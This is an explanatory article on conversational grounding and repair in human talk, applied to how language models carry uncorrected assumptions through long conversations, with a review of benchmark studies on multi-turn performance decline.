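# Conversational repair and the buildup of uncorrected errors in long dialogues with AI models

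## How people establish common ground and repair misunderstandings

Conversational repair is the set of practices speakers use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. A person can start a repair by asking "Which Friday?", by breaking off mid-sentence to replace a word, or by hearing an odd answer and saying "No, I meant the other one." Sociologists and linguists have studied these practices since the 1970s, mostly in recordings of ordinary talk. Psychologists have studied the related question of how two people come to know that they have understood each other.

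Common ground and repair matter for artificial intelligence because people now hold long conversations with language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. It can converse fluently over dozens of turns, but it asks for clarification less often than a person would, so a wrong assumption from an early turn can go uncorrected and affect every later answer.

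Suppose that on Monday 7 December a user asks an assistant for a train "next Friday", meaning Friday the 18th, in the following week. The assistant assumes the 11th, four days away, and finds a train. The user then asks for a hotel and a restaurant, and the assistant chooses both for the 11th as well. English speakers use "next Friday" both ways, so two people could easily have the same misunderstanding. They would probably correct it sooner, though, because of some fairly intricate habits that most speakers never notice they have.

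### Common ground and the work of grounding

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation take themselves to know, believe and assume together. It grows as they talk, and much of it is never stated. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, give the example "Even Connie has read Ulysses". A listener who doesn't object has accepted that Connie read the novel, that other people have read it, and that nobody expected Connie to. Similarly, an assistant that writes "this hotel has rooms on the 11th" assumes a date without stating that it is the right one.

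Philosophers of language held that an assertion joins the common ground unless somebody rejects it. Clark and Schaefer thought this account skipped the step of establishing that the listener has understood. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", or think Ann means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. If neither notices, their beliefs about their common ground diverge, which makes further misunderstandings more likely. Similarly, in the train example, the user takes the 18th as settled after the assistant's first reply, while the assistant continues to treat the 11th as settled.

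Clark and Schaefer argue that contributing to a conversation requires both uttering the right sentence and getting it accepted. In the presentation phase, a speaker puts an utterance forward for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker takes that evidence in. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks how much time Norman gets off work. His listener says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the listener says "oh, only Friday and Monday". The man uttered his question perfectly well the first time, but Clark and Schaefer argue that he had not yet managed to ask it. He could be sure he had asked it only when a fitting answer came back. If the listener had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have learned that the listener took the question to be about money, and they would have needed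 several turns to sort it out.

Grounding is their name for establishing that something said has been understood. Understanding is never perfect, so they require only that the speaker and the partners mutually believe that the partners have understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They call this the grounding criterion. How much understanding is sufficient depends on the purpose, since vagueness that is harmless in gossip can ruin a booking.

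What counts as evidence of understanding? Clark and Schaefer list five kinds, running roughly from weak to strong:

- The partner goes on paying attention.
- The partner starts on a relevant next contribution, such as an answer to a question.
- The partner acknowledges what the speaker said, with a nod or "uh huh".
- The partner demonstrates what they took the speaker to mean, for instance with a paraphrase.
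- The partner repeats the speaker's words verbatim.

The ranking is only rough, as the train example shows. An assistant that answers "There is a train next Friday at 9.14" has repeated the user's own words, which puts the answer at the strong end of the ranking, but the misunderstanding remains because the user and the assistant attach different dates to "next Friday". Answering with "Friday 11 December" ranks one step lower but would expose the mistake at once, because a paraphrase guards against misunderstanding, while verbatim repetition guards only against mishearing.

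In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) distinguish negative evidence, which is any sign that the partner has misheard or misunderstood, from positive evidence that the partner has understood. Speakers who looked only for negative evidence would often assume, with little justification, that they had been understood. So people also look for positive evidence, and they supply a great deal of it. In a corpus of British conversations that Clark and Schaefer relied on, people who asked a question acknowledged the answer 41 percent of the time. The figure was 36 percent face to face and 50 percent on the telephone, presumably because people who can see each other sometimes nod instead of speaking.

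How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Callers to British directory enquiries read back the telephone number they were given, digit by digit, more than 70 percent of the time. Speakers break long numbers and addresses into short pieces and wait for the other person to repeat each one, or they spell out names. Clark and Brennan say that bank accounts, dollar amounts and book titles call for the same care, and travel dates surely do too. They also point out that two partners may apply different standards. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep checking the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied. His checking matters because the child will be working the machine and is more easily satisfied than he is.

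### Who pays for understanding

All this checking takes effort, which people try to limit. In practice, speakers start sentences badly, or grope for a name and hope the listener will supply it, although older accounts held that they should produce clear and concise utterances that listeners would understand at once. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) offered an explanation in *Referring as a collaborative process*, after studying pairs of people who had to agree on how to refer to objects. A speaker would put forward a noun phrase, and the partners would then repair, expand or replace it until both accepted some version. They tried to minimise their joint effort, a tendency now known as the principle of least collaborative effort. A clumsy description that the listener helps to fix can take the pair less effort than a perfect one that the speaker works out alone.

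Whether people economise on joint effort is open to dispute. Davies (2006) tested this principle and its rivals statistically on a set of dialogues coded for how much effort participants put into their utterances. Speakers did try to save effort, but mostly their own, so the principle of least individual effort fitted the data better. The two principles predict the same behaviour in many situations, so this result does not refute the wider theory of grounding, which requires only that people seek evidence of understanding. It does weaken the case that people work together to reduce their shared effort. Someone who types "next Friday" instead of "Friday 18 December" saves a few keystrokes but leaves the other party to notice that the phrase is ambiguous. Whether this saves the pair effort overall depends on whether the other party notices.

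The effort needed to establish common ground depends on the medium. Face to face, saying "okay" takes almost no effort, and a speaker can time it precisely. Clark and Brennan observed that people conversing by keyboard and screen cannot time it nearly as well, and that an acknowledgement may interrupt the other person's typing. Handing over the turn also takes more effort, so people try to do more in each one. Clark and Brennan were writing about the computer terminals of their day, but chatting with an AI assistant is much the same. There are no nods or puzzled looks, and each turn tends to contain a lot. One advantage of writing is that earlier messages stay on the screen, where people can reread them.

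### Trouble and who fixes it

Grounding explains why people check, but what they do when a check fails has been described mostly in conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that works from detailed transcripts of recorded talk. Its founding account of repair is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks. They chose the word "repair" because "correction" was too narrow. People search for a forgotten name, which replaces nothing, and they revise phrases that contained no mistake, as when a speaker cuts off "the bell" to say "the doorbell". Plain errors often go by without comment. They therefore call whatever a repair addresses the trouble source, whether or not anything was wrong with it. A trouble source can be a word, a phrase or a whole turn. Sacks and Schegloff wrote in an unpublished manuscript from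 the beginning of the 1970s that "all talk is repairable."

The person who starts a repair need not be the person who completes it. Call the speaker who produced the trouble source "self" and anybody else "other", and four combinations result, all of which turn up in the recordings:

- Self starts and self repairs. A woman speaks of people who had gone "this year", and goes straight on with "I mean this quarter".
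- Other starts and self repairs. Dan confirms that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan answers "Well he was."
- Self starts and other repairs. A speaker cannot think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts".
- Other starts and other repairs. One speaker says that the group was just "playing around", and the listener puts in "fooling around".

A repair can also fail. When Roger asks Ken for his opinion and Ken says "Hm?", Roger replies that he should forget it.

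Speakers repair their own talk much more often than others repair it for them, which Schegloff and colleagues call the preference for self-correction. "Preference" here refers to how conversation is organised, not to what anyone would like. The speaker gets the earliest chances to make a repair, first within the turn that contains the trouble and then in the brief moment after it ends. Listeners rarely interrupt. They usually wait until the speaker has finished, and often a little longer, which gives the speaker another chance. When listeners do start a repair, they generally just point out the trouble and let the speaker fix it, even when they obviously know the answer. For example, Ken says that someone likes "that waiter over there", Al asks "Wait-er?" and Ken says "Waitress, sorry".

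Outright correction by the listener is rare and tends to be softened into a guess ("Y'mean narrow?") or a joke. The one apparent exception was adults talking to children, which Schegloff and colleagues mention cautiously because they had looked at little material of that kind. They give transcribed examples and phrases such as "the vast majority" but no counts, so their evidence is stronger on how repair is organized than on how often each type occurs. Clark and Brennan explain the same pattern in terms of effort. A speaker can usually fix a phrase within the turn, while a listener who wants it fixed has to take extra turns and still get the speaker's agreement.

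Listeners can also choose how precisely to identify a problem. A listener who says "Huh?" indicates only that something went wrong. "Who?" or "Where?" narrows it down, and a partial repeat such as "One ten?" narrows it further. The strongest form is a candidate understanding, "You mean such-and-such?", which the speaker can confirm with a yes. People tend to prefer the stronger forms, and will break off a weaker one to replace it. One of the recordings shows a small version of the train problem. A visitor says that they are staying until Monday. The listener begins to repeat the words, stops, and says "oh yih mean like a week f'm tomorrow". The visitor agrees, so they settle which Monday is meant in two short turns.

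The 1977 findings concerned English speakers. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, compared them with conversations in three dialects of Tai and found the same organisation. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, made a much broader comparison, using video recordings of informal conversation in twelve languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Russian, Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, which is spoken in Ghana. In about 48 hours of talk, they identified a little over two thousand cases in which a listener started a repair, or roughly one every 1.4 minutes.

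All twelve languages had the same three types of repair initiator: an open one like "Huh?", a request for one missing piece like "Who?", and an offered understanding like "You mean Bob?". Speakers of every language tended to use the most specific type they could. On average, the listener's question and the speaker's fix together were no longer than the utterance they were fixing. The figure of 1.4 minutes excludes repairs that speakers start on their own talk, which are more common, so the full rate of repair is higher. The figure also comes from relaxed, in-person talk, so it doesn't establish the right rate for a typed exchange about trains. The general pattern still carries over. People run into trouble constantly, but each repair takes little effort because they deal with the problem while it is small.

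### Third position, and what happens after it

Some misunderstandings go unrepaired at first because nobody notices them. The speaker thinks the words were clear, and the listener thinks they have understood. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) explains how such misunderstandings come to light. Any reply shows how the listener understood the previous turn, so the first speaker can tell from it that they were misunderstood. In one example, a press officer at a Civil Defense headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters, and she tells him she means the roads. He says "Oh!" and begins again.

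This is third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding of their earlier turn after the reply has revealed it. The original turn is in first position, the mistaken reply in second, and the correction in third. The correction tends to open with "no", may name and reject the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters"), and usually gives the right one after "I mean". It lets the other person replace their mistaken reply with a new answer to the original question.

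Third-position repair follows a reply that shows how the listener understood the speaker's earlier words. That reply can come late, so the repair may come after the third turn. In one of Schegloff's examples, a teenager on a radio phone-in says that suburban kids do not usually rob for the sake of the object. More than a page of transcript later, the host refers to "the kid who robs a store", which reveals the misunderstanding, and the teenager explains that he had meant vandalism, such as broken windows.

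Repair can also come in a fourth position, from the person who misunderstood. In one example, a civil defence director telephones the manager of a truck yard, greets "Phil", gives his own name and asks about requests for trucks. The manager's son, who is also called Phil, has answered the phone, and he replies, "Oh you want my daddy." He realised only from the question about trucks that the greeting was meant for his father. Schegloff had just a handful of such cases and asks readers to treat his account of them with care. He takes their scarcity as a sign that repairs in the earlier positions resolve nearly all misunderstandings.

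Beyond the fourth position, he argues, conversation has no systematic way of catching a divergence in understanding. The trouble may still surface if something makes the old words relevant again, but nothing guarantees this. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* examines a rare case in which a speaker returned to unresolved trouble after the exchange containing it had ended. The speaker explained what had happened but did not go on to revise the earlier response, as a speaker does in fourth-position repair.

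Late repair is also harder because someone has to notice the misunderstanding. A speaker can make a third-position repair only after understanding the reply well enough to see that it rests on a misreading, and usually what the misreading was. If the reply fits both readings, the speaker can't tell from it that anything is wrong. For example, "The 9.14 has seats" could be about the 11th or the 18th.

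People sometimes notice a misunderstanding and let it go, but Schegloff notes that a speaker who does this may also appear to have endorsed the wrong interpretation. In one phone call, Betty remarks to her sister Ann that Ann's husband Bud can't have gone golfing. Ann thinks the remark is about her and complains that she isn't allowed out in a boat. Betty says "Awww" and a moment later asks about Bud again, this time by name, as though for the first time. This was a tactful way to handle the misunderstanding, but it worked only because Betty returned to the question. A user who sees "11 December" in a hotel offer and asks only whether breakfast is included appears to have accepted the date.

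People may also build on a mistake before anyone corrects it. Clark and Brennan advise repairing problems quickly because "faults tend to snowball": a failure to understand one utterance is likely to undermine the next. This idea is still taught. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (Jokinen and Traum, 2026), a summer-school course that covers language models, presents grounding as a trade-off between understanding and effort. Its example of good practice is to correct a mistake early, when it takes less time.

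### The train, position by position

The table follows the trip to "next Friday" through the places where a repair could start.

| Where the repair starts | Who starts it | What it looks like | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same turn | User | The user writes "next Friday, the 18th" | Two words |
| Next turn | Assistant | "Do you mean the 11th or the 18th?" | One short question and a one-word answer |
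| Third position, after the first reply | User | The assistant lists trains for Friday 11 December, and the user writes "No, I meant the 18th" | One wasted search |
| Third position, after the restaurant | User | The same words, prompted by a table for the 11th | A new train, hotel and restaurant, and possibly cancellation fees |
| Fourth position | Assistant | The user mentions having most of next week to pack, and the assistant writes "Oh, you mean the 18th" | Whatever has piled up by then |
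| Nowhere | Nobody | The user turns up at the station on the 18th with a ticket for the 11th | The trip |

The correction itself hardly gets longer from row to row. "No, I meant the 18th" is as short after the restaurant has been chosen as it was after the train, but more work has to be undone. The late correction is also harder to carry out, because the user has corrected one date and the assistant must work out that three separate choices depended on it.

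The person or system responsible for repair also changes from row to row. Only the assistant can ask the question in the next turn. If it answers instead, third-position repair is up to the user, who can start one only if the reply shows which Friday the assistant assumed. An assistant that never asks can still help a good deal by writing out the full date every time, because each mention gives the user another chance to object. If it gives only departure times and prices, the user loses the best chance to correct the mistake. In the fourth position, the assistant would again be responsible for the repair, but it would have to treat a remark about packing as evidence about a request made several turns earlier, which even people seldom need to do.

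A chat model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies (its assistant history). When the user asks for a restaurant, the model reads the whole exchange again, including the parts about the train and the hotel. By then, "next Friday" appears in the text once, while the 11th of December may appear several times in the model's own replies.

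## What it means for errors to build up, and how the decline is measured

The wrong date in the train example is a carried-forward error, meaning a mistake or wrong assumption in one turn that later turns rely on. Long conversations also go wrong for other reasons, which need different remedies.

Forgetting is nearly the opposite of carrying an error forward. Suppose the user had written "Friday the 18th" at the start and the assistant, thirty messages later, asked which day the trip was. The correct date has stopped influencing the replies, and repeating it would probably be enough. When an error is carried forward, a wrong fact keeps influencing the replies, so someone has to withdraw it, supply the right one, and redo whatever depended on it.

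The last reply can also contain a fresh mistake. For example, the assistant may have the right date throughout but misread a restaurant's opening hours, as it would have done if the user had asked about nothing else. The user may also change their mind. Suppose they ask for a train on the 11th, get one, and then decide to travel a week later. If the assistant still books the hotel for the 11th, the old date has become a carried-forward error, although it was correct when the user and the assistant first used it.

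These cases are hard to tell apart from the final reply alone. To identify a carried-forward error, researchers have to find the turn it came from and show that the later reply would have been different without the error. Most have used a coarser measure, which is how much worse a model does on a task in a conversation than on the same task in a single message.

### Why the rate of repair matters

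A simple model shows how much depends on repair. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Call an error live if the conversation still relies on it. Then:

live errors next turn = g × live errors now + p

Here p is the number of new errors per turn, and g = 1 + a − r, where a is the rate at which errors breed other errors and r is the rate of repair. An assistant that makes one new error every ten turns has a p of 0.1. Starting from none, the number of live errors after n turns is p(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g), which gives these averages:

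| With p = 0.1 throughout | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half repaired each turn, no breeding (a = 0, r = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 percent repaired each turn, no breeding (a = 0, r = 0.02) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 percent repaired each turn, with breeding (a = 0.1, r = 0.02) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 25.9 |

The assistant makes new errors at the same rate in every row. If r is larger than a, the total levels off at p/(r − a). This limit is 0.2 in the first row, where the total reaches it almost at once, and 5 in the second, where the total takes well over a hundred turns to come close. If a is at least as large as r, the total grows for as long as the conversation lasts. Clark and Brennan's remark that faults tend to snowball means here that a is above zero.

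The last two rows differ by only a tenth of an error after five turns, but by a factor of nine after forty. Many of the tests described below last fewer than ten turns, so they could easily miss breeding even if it were strong.

This simplifies real conversations, where a wrong date does more harm than a wrong adjective. Also, r presumably falls the longer an error goes uncorrected, since Schegloff found no systematic way of catching a misunderstanding after the fourth position.

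### One instruction, delivered in pieces

The best-known measurement of the decline comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took instructions that models handle well in one message and had a simulated user deliver them over several messages. One maths problem asks how much profit a man makes if he buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and thereby raises its value by 150 percent. In the split version, the user first says only that a friend has sold his home and asks what the profit was. The purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value follow in separate messages. Laban and colleagues call each piece a shard and the whole exchange a sharded conversation. A model that names a profit after the second message has to make up the sale price.

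They did this for six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising around twenty documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. They ran every instruction ten times in every condition with 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

There were three main conditions:

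- **Full:** the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** the model gets all the pieces in one message, as a list of bullet points.
- **Sharded:** the model gets at most one new piece per turn and replies each time.

The concatenated condition is a control. If rewording the instruction had lost information, models would have done badly in this condition too, but they kept 95.1 percent of their score on the original instruction on average. The rewording therefore explains little of the decline in the sharded condition.

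Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had the whole instruction and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, so if the model being tested asked about the repairs, the next piece would cover them. GPT-4o-mini rarely objected to a wrong answer, though a person might have. The tested model was not warned that information was missing. The program scored each attempted answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out.

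Laban and colleagues report that scores fell from about 90 points to 65. Every model did worse on every task in the sharded condition than in the full one. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. They also report an average relative drop of 39 percent, although a fall from 90 to 65 is a drop of only 28 percent. The 39 percent is the average of the relative losses across tasks and models, so GPT-4.1's fall from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries counts about as much as its fall on database queries, although it lost far fewer points.

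Conversation does not always cause such losses. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate German documents into English, with the user supplying two more sentences each turn, and neither model got worse. A translator can handle each pair of sentences separately, so a mistake in the first pair hardly affects the fifth. In the house problem, each new fact changes the whole answer, so a model that has already committed to an answer must revise it.

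### Lower ability or less consistency?

An average can fall because a model can no longer do a task or because it now succeeds only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separated the two by running each instruction N = 10 times and scoring each run from 0 to 100. Writing S₁ to S_N for the scores, they define:

- average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
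- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

They calculate these for each instruction and then average over instructions. Their example has ten instructions. When each is given in full, a model always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so P is 90, A is 90 and U is 0. Suppose P drops to 60 in conversation. The model might now always solve six instructions and never the other four, so A is 60 and U is still 0. Or it might solve the same nine, but each in only six or seven of the ten runs, so A is still 90 and U rises to 90.

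The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. In sharded conversations, a good run and a bad run of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The stronger models were more reliable when they got everything in one message, but they lost that advantage in sharded conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 to 50, while that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 49 to 56.

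"Aptitude" is a generous measure, though. On a task with a right answer, a model that solves an instruction in only two of ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 on that instruction. A small loss of aptitude therefore means that the model can usually still find the answer in ten tries. A user normally has one conversation, so the rise in unreliability matters more to them than the loss of aptitude.

To test whether the benchmark's results depend on how finely it splits instructions, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions that had eight pieces and regrouped the pieces, so that the user delivered the same content in one to eight messages. They tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Most of the increase in unreliability came with the move from one message to two, which raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. Laban and colleagues conclude that finer splitting makes little further difference. That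 fits GPT-4o-mini fairly well, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, to 71 with eight messages. All 31 instructions were also more complicated than the benchmark's average, so splitting a simple request into two messages may well do less harm.

Laban and colleagues also lowered the models' temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word. At zero, a model is nearly deterministic. With the full instruction, this setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 for both models, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. They explain that a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. This supports the idea that early replies shape later ones, though conversations can also diverge without an error.

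### What newer models lose

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark's 627 instructions in September 2026 on five models, including GPT-4o, so newer models can be compared with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between full and sharded scores was .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. The two newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lose less than GPT-4o but still lose a good deal. Grok had the highest score of the five on full instructions but not the smallest gap, so doing well on single messages does not guarantee doing well in conversation. Li and colleagues limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, which may have hurt models that tend to write long replies.

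A second replication from the same month found larger losses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 of the same tasks, leaving out captions and summaries. Across eight models, mean accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 55.4 percent when the user spread the instruction over several turns. Four of the newest models did as follows, with the score for one message first and the score for several turns second:

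| Model | Python functions | Maths | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

The drop in programming scores has clearly shrunk. In the original study, GPT-4o fell from 88 to 61 on Python functions; Gemini 3.7 Flash later showed no drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in coding agents, which carry out software tasks in many steps, has carried over to conversation.

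Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in conversation. They range from open models that people can run themselves to commercial ones from different companies, and such different models would not normally have such similar scores. Something about the database conversations may be limiting the scores, in which case the database column overstates how much the models themselves get wrong.

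GPT-5.6 Luna appears in both replications. Its average loss is about 30 points in the table, against 13.7 for Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues included captions and summaries, where scores are low and have less room to fall. But even if those two tasks had shown no loss, the other four would average only about 20 points, so the rest of the difference must come from details such as the simulated user and the settings. The evidence that the gap persists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size. The strongest models on sale in December 2026 are newer than any of these models, so their gap may be smaller.

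In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before the model answers. They split up 750 questions that each depend on several facts and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models. Answers lost 11.7 percent of their quality on average when the search used everything the user had said so far, and 16.3 percent when it used only the latest message. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100, but its unreliability nearly doubled, so a user would still notice differences between conversations.

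Handa and Azad also used the concatenated condition to find out where the losses came from. For four of the seven search methods, rewording the question caused the entire loss, and spreading the pieces over several turns recovered some of it. Plain keyword search lost 11.7 points to the rewording and regained 5.2 in conversation, because every new message triggered a new search. In the original benchmark, by contrast, the concatenated list barely lowered scores. Even when the search found every passage needed in both conditions, answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower. These results suggest that the "conversation penalty" can have different causes in different systems, and that persisting errors account for only part of it.

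### When the user changes the request

In a sharded conversation, the user wants the same thing throughout but states it over several turns. Real users also change their requests, so information that was correct earlier in the conversation can become outdated.

Chen and colleagues tested this with small insertions in conversations. In one example, a user asks for the price of four bags, suggests two instead partway through, and then accepts or rejects the change. Rejecting it leaves the task unchanged, yet accuracy fell by 8.1 points compared with the same conversation without the suggestion. Accepting it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. When a rejected suggestion turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer contained the rejected material about 60 percent of the time. After an accepted change, the old requirement appeared in 31 percent of the new errors. Chen and colleagues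 think models tend to treat whatever a user has mentioned as still in force.

Part of this drop occurs even without multiple turns, since accuracy also fell by 7.5 points when the task, the suggestion and its rejection were all in one message. Simply adding two messages that clarified a requirement without changing it lowered the mean score by another 4.4 points. The progress in programming also seems rather fragile. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had lost nothing on Python functions when the instruction came in pieces, fell from 99 to 68 with the clarifications added, and to 44 when the user changed the function's name.

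In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations from three kinds of change. The user could reveal a new detail, revise an old one, or switch to a task that shared some details with the last one, such as booking a restaurant after finding it. They ended every conversation with a task that had a known answer so that they could score the final turn automatically. With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's score on school maths problems fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent.

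The three kinds did very different amounts of harm. When each was tested alone on maths, GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0 to 96.0 with details revealed gradually, to 97.0 with details revised, and to 87.5 with tasks switched. Tack and colleagues also asked the older GPT-5.1 to say, after each turn, what the user currently wanted. It was right 98 percent of the time after two new details and 82 percent of the time after two switches, so it often lost track of the request itself. Maths may not be typical, however. On questions that required searching for information, revealing details gradually did the most harm, lowering GPT-5.5's score from 65 to 46.

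A loss of 3 points on maths is surprisingly small, given that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18 and 30 points on problems from the same collection. This may be partly because the models differ and Tack and colleagues withheld only two details. The wording may also matter, because their simulated user introduced a late detail with a phrase like "Wait, I forgot to mention", which signals that any earlier answer rested on incomplete information. People mark their own repairs in much the same way, and models may benefit from the signal.

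Some of the largest drops in this study are weak evidence of misunderstanding. On a set of real software problems, GPT-5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero and Grok 4.20 from 84 percent to zero. Tack and colleagues explain that several models used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files. DeepSeek V3.2, which had a limit of 200, scored 76 percent in both conditions.

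### Do the losses keep growing?

Worse performance over several messages than in a single message shows that something goes wrong, but buildup also implies that performance keeps declining as the conversation goes on. Measuring this decline requires testing at more than one point.

For *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (July 2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues gave six models 542 small Python tasks, each as an eight-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model wrote a function. In later turns, the user asked for changes such as checking inputs, accepting more kinds of input, or storing earlier results, while keeping what already worked. After every turn, they ran the original tests again. By the end, the models had lost previously correct behaviour on 40 to 73 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. The share of tests that passed fell from 90.2 to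 72.4 percent for GPT-4o and from 76.1 to 31.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

GPT-4o fell to 75.9 percent by the third turn, then lost barely a point over the next four turns and a couple more in the last. Five of the six models had their biggest losses in the second or third turn. If errors had been quickly causing new ones, the losses should have grown from turn to turn. Instead, the code breaks early and mostly stays broken, so in the simple model, GPT-4o's curve fits a low rate of repair better than a high rate of errors causing new ones.

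Ma and colleagues also read through 384 failures and attributed 21 percent to losing earlier context and 56 percent to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements. In the most common kind of conflict, the model added an input check so strict that it rejected inputs the original task allowed. This is evidence that forgetting is not the main problem. But an overstrict check is a new mistake when the model first writes it, and becomes a carried-forward error only if later versions of the program keep it. The study also did not test models on all eight requests at once. The finished program is much more complicated than the first function, so a model might have got some of it wrong even with every request in a single message.

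Measurements on newer models show a similar early drop. When Chen and colleagues inserted up to four rounds of clarification or of rejected suggestions, the first round lowered scores the most on average. Later rounds generally lowered them further, and the total loss after four rounds was 8.1 points for clarifications and 20.8 for rejected suggestions. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for models that call software tools, follows each opening request with two more that depend on the conversation so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests, fell to about 65 percent on the first follow-up, and recovered 3.2 points to reach 68.6 percent on the second. This comparison is weaker than the others because the follow-ups are different tasks from the opening requests, and the grading model did not have the earlier tool results.

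Performance typically drops sharply at the first complication, then declines more slowly or levels off. There is good evidence that errors persist, but much less that they cause new ones. These conversations are too short to settle what happens in a dialogue of fifty turns, because slowly repaired errors and errors that cause new ones look similar over the first few turns.

### What the scores leave out

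The studies also differ in which answer they score. Laban and colleagues give a conversation the score of its best attempt, and Handa and Azad follow them. Li and colleagues score only the last reply, as do Chen and colleagues and Tack and colleagues. If an assistant happens to pick the correct date, the 18th, when it looks for a train but then uses the 11th when it looks for a hotel, it gets full marks under the first rule and none under the second. In the original benchmark, the conversation would stop at the correct answer, before the assistant could make the mistake.

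Scoring only the model's best attempt gives it several chances in a conversation but just one with the full instruction, so the 39 percent drop probably understates the problem, as Laban and colleagues point out. Scoring the last reply is closer to what a user ends up with, but it can lower a model's score for ending on a remark instead of repeating a correct answer it had already given.

Neither rule measures how much repair took place. In the illustration above, an assistant that made 0.1 new errors per turn, with 2 percent of live errors repaired each turn, had about 1.7 live errors after 20 turns. An assistant that makes 0.83 new errors per turn, with half of the live ones repaired, would get the same final score. But the first needs better repair, while the second needs to make fewer errors. If the user then stopped adding requests, the second assistant would have about 0.2 live errors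 left after three more turns, and the first would still have 1.6.

Scoring every turn can show that a model repaired some errors, but not how many. Ma and colleagues write that no model showed sustained recovery after its quality had dropped, and none returned to its starting score. But Qwen3-32B rose from 49.5 percent of tests passed in the third turn to 66.5 percent in the sixth, before falling to 57.9 percent. Repairs must have added at least 17 points over those three turns, and possibly more, since new failures may have hidden some of the gain. Averages for each turn show only the difference between breakage and repair. Tracking when each test first fails and when it passes again would give the rate of each.

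## Why models hold on to their earlier answers

If a user asks for a train "next Friday" and a chat model finds one for the 11th, the model never has to interpret the phrase again, because its reply already gives a date.

### How a guess becomes evidence

Suppose the trip takes five requests: a train, a hotel, a restaurant, museum tickets and finally an itinerary.

1. The user asks for a train "next Friday". Say the model gives the 11th a probability of 60 percent and the 18th a probability of 40 percent. It has to write something, and it writes "Friday 11 December". A model that was 99 percent sure would have written the same words, so the reply contains the date but not the doubt.
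2. The user asks for a hotel. The model now reads an ambiguous phrase, a reply with a definite date, and a new request that doesn't complain about that date. A hotel for the 11th is by far the likeliest continuation.
3. The user asks for a restaurant. Two earlier replies give the same date, although the second only copied the first.
4. The user asks for museum tickets, and a fourth reply adds the same date again.
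5. The user asks for an itinerary. Four replies now give the 11th, and an itinerary for the 18th would contradict almost everything in the conversation.

Some of this is reasonable. Clark and Schaefer counted a relevant next contribution as evidence of understanding, and a user who wanted the 18th might well have objected by now. Let d be the chance that such a user notices the date and objects, each time a reply mentions it. After n mentions without an objection, the probability of the 11th should be:

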